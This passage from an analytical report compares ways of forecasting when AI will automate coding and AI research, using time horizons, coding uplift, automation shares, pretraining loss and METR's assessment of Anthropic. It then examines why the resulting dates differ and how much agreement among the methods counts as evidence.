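| 99% | 100x | 970,000 | 5.4 years |

Kwa's simulations do not keep growth constant. He modeled the rate at which algorithmic efficiency, *S*, improves as

rate of improvement = (*L*/(1 − *f*))^*α* × *C*^*ζ* × *S*^(1 − *β*)

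*L* is the number of human researchers and *C* is computing power. As AI takes over more tasks, the same people can focus on fewer, so *L*/(1 − *f*) rises and algorithms improve faster. A higher *β* means each further improvement is harder to find. Kwa also assumed that computing power would grow more slowly after 2029. These effects partly offset each other, and the median date for 99% automation was in 2032.

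The formula also shows why people disagree about how much a given uplift speeds up AI progress. Kwa's ranges put *α* between about 0.1 and 0.35. Even at 0.35, doubling the rate of progress takes a sevenfold speed-up of human work. Redwood Research guesses that doubling it takes a fivefold speed-up, which implies an *α* of 0.43, while Anthropic estimates about 40-fold, which implies 0.19. METR's finding that the rate of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled therefore suggests either that AI was already speeding up people's work a great deal or that labor matters more than Kwa assumed.

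Kwa's model also gives a reason for the exponential growth that Lifland and colleagues assumed. If uplift equals 1/(1 − *f*), then AI's contribution, uplift minus 1, equals *f*/(1 − *f*), which grows exponentially whenever effective compute does. With 1/*v* = 3 and 13-fold annual growth in effective compute, AI's contribution doubles every ten months. Kokotajlo's doubling time of five months requires a 1/*v* of about 1.5, the lowest value in Kwa's range. Kwa's METR colleague David Rein would start the range at 2.1, which gives a doubling time of nearly seven months.

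Kwa suggested measuring *f* with trials of how much AI speeds people up, surveys of AI company staff, or records of people using coding agents. Repeating the trials over time would help estimate *v*. He did not expect to be able to test the model on earlier years, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

AI companies have started to publish estimates of how much of their own work is automated. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that AI does most of the work from general instructions while people supervise. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and grouped them into a hierarchy, with 378 narrow categories at the lowest level. Claude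 investigated how people and AI did each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude rated that work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. No category had reached full autonomy, but AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work.

Neither 26% nor 90% is Kwa's *f*, because people still spend time supervising the work that Claude leads, and Claude also saves them time on work that it doesn't lead. Putting 26% into his formula gives a speed-up of 1.35x, and putting in 90% gives 10x.

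The rise from less than 1% to 26% is also too fast to fit Kwa's curve. With 1/*v* = 3, effective compute would have to grow more than 40,000-fold in six months. More likely, many kinds of work were just below the threshold for "led" in February and crossed it at about the same time. If the trend continued, Claude would lead 99% of the work by mid-2027, but people would still be supervising all of it, so the company might not have an AC.

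The share of code that AI writes is easier to measure but even less informative. The Next Web's figure of 80% for Anthropic would mean a fivefold speed-up if the lines people still write took them as long as the lines AI now writes used to. Redwood Research argued in 2025 that engineers would probably be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of little value.

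### Training loss

Pretraining loss measures how well a language model predicts text after the first stage of training, with lower values meaning better predictions. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given "I really like", the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to "chocolate", do the same for each token in the text, and average the results. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

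*The Direct Approach* (Epoch AI, 2023) proposes placing a milestone on this scale at the point where a judge can't tell AI-written text from human-written text of a chosen length, such as a scientific paper. An AI that could write papers indistinguishable from a scientist's could presumably do the thinking that goes into them.

The length follows from *δ*, the model's loss minus the lowest loss that any predictor could reach. Each token a perfect judge reads raises the log odds of the right answer by about *δ* on average. Starting from even odds, the judge needs about ln 9/*δ* tokens to be 90% sure. If *δ* is 0.01, that is about 220 tokens, or a couple of paragraphs. To keep the judge less than 90% sure for 11,000 tokens, about the length of a paper, the model needs a *δ* of 0.0002.

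This gives loss a threshold with a clear meaning, but probably a stricter one than AC or SAR requires, because an AI could do excellent research in a style that is easy to recognize. Calculating *δ* also requires the lowest possible loss, which nobody knows. For a model with a loss of 0.76, the judge needs about 37 tokens if the lowest possible loss is 0.70, but 220 if it is 0.75.

Outsiders had little data on the losses of leading models until 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed loss as a common measure for AI companies and put the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expected more transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, but did not tie that range to a milestone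 such as AC.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss record, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take a little over three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one.

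Neither rate is a safe basis for a forecast. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep part of the record reflects OpenAI catching up, and the loss should fall more slowly once it has. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises possible problems with the data. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, which can change the loss without any change in ability, and its test set is small.

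Even a perfectly measured loss does not determine what a model can do, because it leaves out everything the model learns after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. If these are ECI scores, as they appear to be, the gap corresponds to more than four doublings of the time horizon. Loss also hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while AI became far more useful.

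The reverse happened in 2026, when loss improved faster while ECI stayed closer to its trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible explanation from METR researchers, which is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs. A model could predict text better than its predecessor but benefit less from reasoning at length, so its benchmark scores would rise less than expected from its loss.

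AC and SAR may therefore have no loss threshold. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it plausible that companies could reach SAR by training models further at current levels of loss. They also point out that a company could manipulate the measure, since a model that never writes the letter Z has an infinite loss on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's own curve in response to OpenAI's, values loss for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining, which is a narrower use than dating a milestone.

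### Uncertainty about the present and the threshold

The table shows how much the date of AC changes across plausible ranges for AI's present position on each scale and for the threshold. It assumes doubling times of 3.6 months for the time horizon and five months for AI's contribution to coding. It also uses Kwa's model with 1/*v* = 3 and constant growth. The tenfold range for revenue is only an illustration.

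| Scale | Range for the present | Effect on date | Range for AC | Effect on date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 20 to 80 hours | 7 months | 2,000 to 250,000 hours | 25 months |
| Coding uplift | 1.2x to 4x | 20 months | 20x to 32x | 4 months |
| Revenue | Known closely | Almost none | Tenfold | 12 to 17 months |
| Automated share | 25% to 50% | 15 months | 95% to 99% | 23 months |
| Training loss | Known to each company | Almost none | No estimate | Unknown |

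Revenue and model loss are the easiest scales to measure, since companies can calculate both precisely, but they are the least useful for predicting when AC will arrive. Forecasters have only guesses about the revenue at AC and no guess about the loss. The threshold for coding uplift is fairly clear because uplift is close to what AC means, but estimates of its present value differ enough to move the predicted date by more than a year and a half.

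The problem with uplift is easier to work on, since researchers can measure how much AI helps engineers today but can't observe the time horizon or revenue at AC until AC arrives. They would need to measure uplift soon, while engineers are still willing to do some of their tasks without AI, because the measurement compares work with and without it.

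## When different metrics give different dates

On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project published several forecasts of when SAR would arrive, each based on a different measure of AI progress. The dates ran from February 2027 to mid-2028. The same people forecast the same milestone each time, so the spread of about 16 months comes from the measures and from assumptions about how they will grow.

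### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The project made these forecasts in response to METR's assessment of Anthropic, published five days earlier. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

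The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of ECI. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last estimate might be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

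METR also guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this because, as Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, along with METR's reasons for crediting AI. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the full version.

Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company publicly said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR saw the private version of the same document and calculated from it that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. A second METR publication, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's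 early warning threshold. People can evidently disagree about whether AI had reached a threshold by a past date, even when they have the same data.

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the estimate covers "well specified tasks". This limit matters for SAR because researchers need taste most when nobody has specified the task, and progress on such tasks may not have doubled.

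### Five ways to date SAR

Lifland and colleagues took METR's figures to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. This is roughly 80% of a doubling, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup this large by November.

**Research taste.** The simplest method divides the gap between AI's present research taste and that of the best human researchers by the recent rate of progress. It gives July or September 2027, 8 or 10 months after the forecast, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its parameters. If progress is 1.3 times the historical rate instead of twice, SAR arrives 12 to 15 months after the forecast, between November 2027 and February 2028. With no acceleration, it arrives between March and July 2028. METR's finding therefore accounts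 for less than a year of the difference from a forecast at the old pace. The rest depends on how good AI's taste already is, which forecasters know little about. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which is developing a test of research taste, put Claude Opus 5 level with expert humans, but only on tasks with checkable answers.

**Labor uplift.** This method extrapolates the speedup that staff report getting from AI, assuming exponential growth, and gives a date of mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues think the exponential may be too slow because it ignores AI's growing help with research, and that the staff may be too optimistic. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a survey of the company's staff provided little evidence about risk. It criticized the survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get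 well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

Anthropic's chart shows the share of the company's research at each level of automation, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Extrapolating the trend in those shares gives a date of late 2027. This method also leaves out any further speedup from automation.

**Uplift per ECI point.** Lifland and colleagues infer that each additional ECI point has recently multiplied uplift by a larger factor than before, and they extrapolate that factor's growth linearly. Suppose the factor used to be 1.05 and is now 1.10. A gain of 15 points used to about double uplift and now about quadruples it. If the factor rises to 1.15, the next 15 points will multiply uplift by about eight. The method gives December 2027 if staff reports of past uplift are accurate. If AI was hardly automating anything a year ago, all of today's uplift arrived within 12 months, so the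 factor must have risen faster, and the forecast moves five months earlier, to July 2027.

**The filtered model.** The AI Futures Model runs many simulations with different parameters. Lifland and colleagues kept those in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026, and the median date for SAR among them was February 2027. This is earlier than the research taste method's date because AI keeps accelerating research in the simulations and its research taste usually starts at a higher level. In the median case, it starts at the level of a median human researcher.

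With Kokotajlo's August settings, at least 96% of simulations had a smaller speedup than METR's figures imply, so the result comes from unusual runs. When Lifland and colleagues also required a 1.2x speedup in May, the dates moved later, because most of the runs kept until then had grown faster between May and November than the figures for those two months allow.

| Method | What it extends | What marks SAR | Assumption about growth | SAR arrives |
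|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's skill at choosing research directions | Taste of the best human researchers | Recent pace stays constant | July or September 2027 |
| Labor uplift | Speedup reported by staff | An uplift high enough for SAR | Exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Share of research at each level | AI doing the research without people | Recent trend continues | Late 2027 |
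| Uplift per ECI point | Factor by which each point raises uplift | An uplift high enough for SAR | Factor rises in a straight line | July or December 2027 |
| Filtered model | Simulations with a 1.7x speedup in November 2026 | The model's own definition of SAR | AI speeds up research further | February 2027 |

The earliest date depends on whether progress keeps accelerating. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent this. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI.) METR's finding supports including this feedback in the estimate, but doesn't settle how strong it is.

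### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

Eleven days after the AI Futures Project's update, Naam argued that such forecasts are far too early, because 80% horizons estimated from ECI scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

A factor of 33 is about five doublings (2⁵ = 32), which take 18 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and 20 months if it doubles every four. A factor of 41 adds about another month. Someone who chose the horizon an AI needs on real work and read the date off METR's chart without adjustment would get a date more than a year and a half too early.

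The horizons in the *AI 2027* scenario were longer still, at 111 times OpenAI's figure and 114 times Google's. Yet Lifland and colleagues put the world five months ahead of that scenario on their measure of how much AI speeds up research. In August, they had compared progress across a wider set of measures and put it at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

OpenAI's data come from its November 2026 report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which tracks how often coding agents complete research tasks without human intervention. The company grouped the tasks by estimated human effort, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). METR times people on many of its tasks and uses a program to score the results, so OpenAI's and METR's horizons differ in units and standard of success.

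EconoTimes gives March and October success rates for two ranges of task length. Fitting METR's logistic curve through the middle of each range gives rough 50% and 80% horizons for each month.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| 50% horizon from the fit | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon from the fit | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

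The October figure for the 80% horizon is close to the roughly 12 minutes that Naam's ratios imply, but it is an extrapolation, since neither range has a success rate anywhere near 80%. The fit still suggests why Naam found such slow growth. The agents improved a lot on tasks of several hours, and the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, but the curve also became flatter, so the 80% horizon hardly moved.

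Whether a milestone counts as reached depends on the standard of success. An earlier OpenAI report, *Research acceleration* (2026), announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated research intern. OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, OpenAI's agents finished only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks by themselves. The announcement and the 35% figure can both be true, because an intern can get help and does not have to succeed every time.

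OpenAI's next goal is to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028. This is a weaker milestone than SAR, but its date is later than the ones four of the AI Futures Project's five methods give for SAR. However, OpenAI's date is a target rather than a forecast.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, says AI is automating some parts of AI research, with people still involved, but finds no significant acceleration of the research from end to end. Weeks later, METR reported a doubling at Anthropic, so a forecaster's date for SAR could depend on which company's evidence they use.

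### Replies to Naam

Naam answers critics who think ECI is the wrong basis for the comparison. A forecaster can instead use METR's figure of about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra at 50% reliability. If OpenAI's agents mostly ran on that model in October, the gap to the 2.2 hours in the table is a factor of 18, which is 4.2 doublings, or 15 months. Changing the basis therefore shrinks the gap but does not remove it.

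Another objection is that slow progress at the other two companies might not matter, because SAR arrives when the first company reaches it and Anthropic may be far ahead. But Anthropic's lead could explain the whole gap only if it had much better private models, or a much better way of using them. Five doublings of the time horizon correspond to more than 20 ECI points, and the best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic have been within a few points of each other.

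The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. Suppose the success curve has a slope of *β* = 1. If 10% of the tasks are impossible, the 80% horizon is half as long as it would be without them. If 15% are impossible, it is a quarter as long, and if 20% are, there is no 80% horizon. A modest share of impossible tasks could therefore account for one or two of the five doublings. But if that share stays the same, the horizon should still grow at its usual pace, so a constant share cannot explain why the gap is widening.

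A difference in units could explain even more of the gap. METR measures how long tasks take people with little context. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own researchers, they will be much shorter for the same work, perhaps by a factor of 5 to 18, which is how much faster maintainers were than outsiders in METR's small comparison. Dividing the 33-fold gap by those factors leaves a gap of about 2 to 7. The low end matches Redwood Research's estimate that horizons are two or three times shorter on random tasks at AI companies than on METR's tasks.

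Some forecasters had already allowed for such a gap. Lifland's 2025 threshold for a superhuman coder included a factor of 20 for it. Replacing his 20 with Naam's 33 adds only 0.7 doublings, or less than three months. Naam's comparison is therefore a stronger objection to applying METR's horizons directly to real jobs than to setting very high thresholds to allow for the gap.

### Telling a threshold difference from a trend difference

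Two metrics can give different dates because one has a lower score for the same AI or because it grows more slowly. The remedy depends on which it is. Let *H*₁ and *H*₂ be the horizons of the same AI on two sets of tasks, with doubling times *D*₁ and *D*₂. Their ratio after *t* months is

*H*₁/*H*₂ × 2^(*t*/*D*₁ − *t*/*D*₂)

If the doubling times are equal, the exponent is zero and the ratio is constant, so multiplying the threshold by that ratio makes both sets of tasks give the same date. If the doubling times differ, no fixed multiplier will work.

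For example, on METR's scale, the 50% horizon is 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, so it reaches 2,000 hours in 20 months. OpenAI's internal horizon is 2.2 hours and doubles every five months, so it takes 49 months. If it doubled every 3.6 months, it would take 35. About 15 months of the 29-month difference therefore come from the lower starting level, and about 14 from slower growth. Raising the threshold on METR's scale 18-fold would remove the first part. The second part is a real disagreement about how fast AI is improving at this kind of work.

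The disagreement may still be about the sample of tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to run models and serve them to users. If researchers split their requests equally between these two kinds, the overall success rate would be 52%. If they got used to the agents and 70% of their requests were for the harder kind, the rate would fall to 41% without any change in the AI. OpenAI reported in September that its agents were handling increasingly complex tasks, so a shift like this is plausible.

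A company could check why the horizon grows more slowly in everyday use by keeping a sample of tasks from one month and running each new model on it. If the horizon on that sample grew as fast as METR's, the slower growth in everyday use would come from researchers asking for harder work. The company would also have to record costs. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents, while SAR can use at most 1% of its company's computing power.

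Forecasters can check the SAR dates in a similar way, by working out what each method predicts for the date another method gives. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 4x in April and, according to Cotra, about 12x in the autumn. If the two figures are comparable and six months apart, AI's contribution (uplift minus 1) doubled every 3.2 months. At that rate, uplift would be about 120x in September 2027, one of the dates based on research taste, and about 840x in mid-2028, the date based on labor uplift.

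Readers who think 120x uplift is enough for SAR should lower the uplift threshold and accept the earlier date. But anyone who expects uplift to be far below 120x by that date disagrees about the trend, and changing the threshold would hide that disagreement.

### When agreement is evidence

Four of the five methods put SAR in 2027, which seems to make that year more likely. How much more depends on whether the methods could be wrong for the same reason. If *n* methods each have a typical error of *σ* months, and *ρ* is the correlation between the errors of any two, the average of their dates has a typical error of

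*σ* √((1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)/*n*)

If three methods each have a typical error of 12 months, their average is off by about 7 months when the errors are unrelated and about 11 when their correlation is 0.8. At that correlation, the second and third methods barely reduce the error, and adding two more changes almost nothing. Strongly correlated methods also tend to give similar dates whether or not those dates are right.

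In the August 2026 forecasts, Kokotajlo got nearly the same date for AC from the time horizon, coding uplift and revenue. All three dates depended on his own parameters and on one model of how computing power grows and how much AI helps with research. If that model was wrong, all three dates would be wrong in the same direction.

A fourth check, which slowed the *AI 2027* scenario to 75% of its original pace, gave mid-2027 for AC. It used a different calculation, but Kokotajlo also co-wrote the scenario. METR's assessment, published less than three months later, implied a speedup to which the shared model had assigned a very low probability. The agreement between the three methods had given no warning of this, because all three relied on the part of the model that produced that probability.

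The November methods also have overlapping inputs. Research taste and the filtered model both depend on METR's estimate of the recent pace. Labor uplift and the December version of uplift per ECI point both depend on what Anthropic's staff say about their own productivity. Automation levels use Claude's ratings of Anthropic's internal records. A change in how one company works, or an error in what it reports, could affect every date in the table.

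One way to find forecasts that share inputs is to change a single input and see which dates move. If METR's doubling is really a 1.3-fold increase, the research taste date moves several months later and the filtered model keeps a different, slower set of simulations, but the labor uplift date does not move. Agreement between research taste and the filtered model is therefore little more evidence than one forecast alone, while agreement between either of them and labor uplift is stronger evidence.

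The methods also have to be able to give different answers. Cotra calculates how much AI must be speeding up researchers if overall progress has doubled. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they must be improving about two to three times as fast as before. Labor is only one input to better algorithms, and if computing power for experiments matters equally, researchers must be working four to nine times as fast. Ideas also get harder to find as research speeds up, which raises the figure to about 10x, close to the 12x that staff report.

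The two numbers come from different evidence, benchmark scores and people's impressions, so the match is some evidence that they are right. But Redwood Research and Anthropic made the same conversion with different assumptions and got about 5x and about 40x. A survey result anywhere between those values would have matched somebody's calculation, so 12x was a weak test of any of them. The test would have been harder if Cotra had fixed the assumptions before anyone asked the staff.
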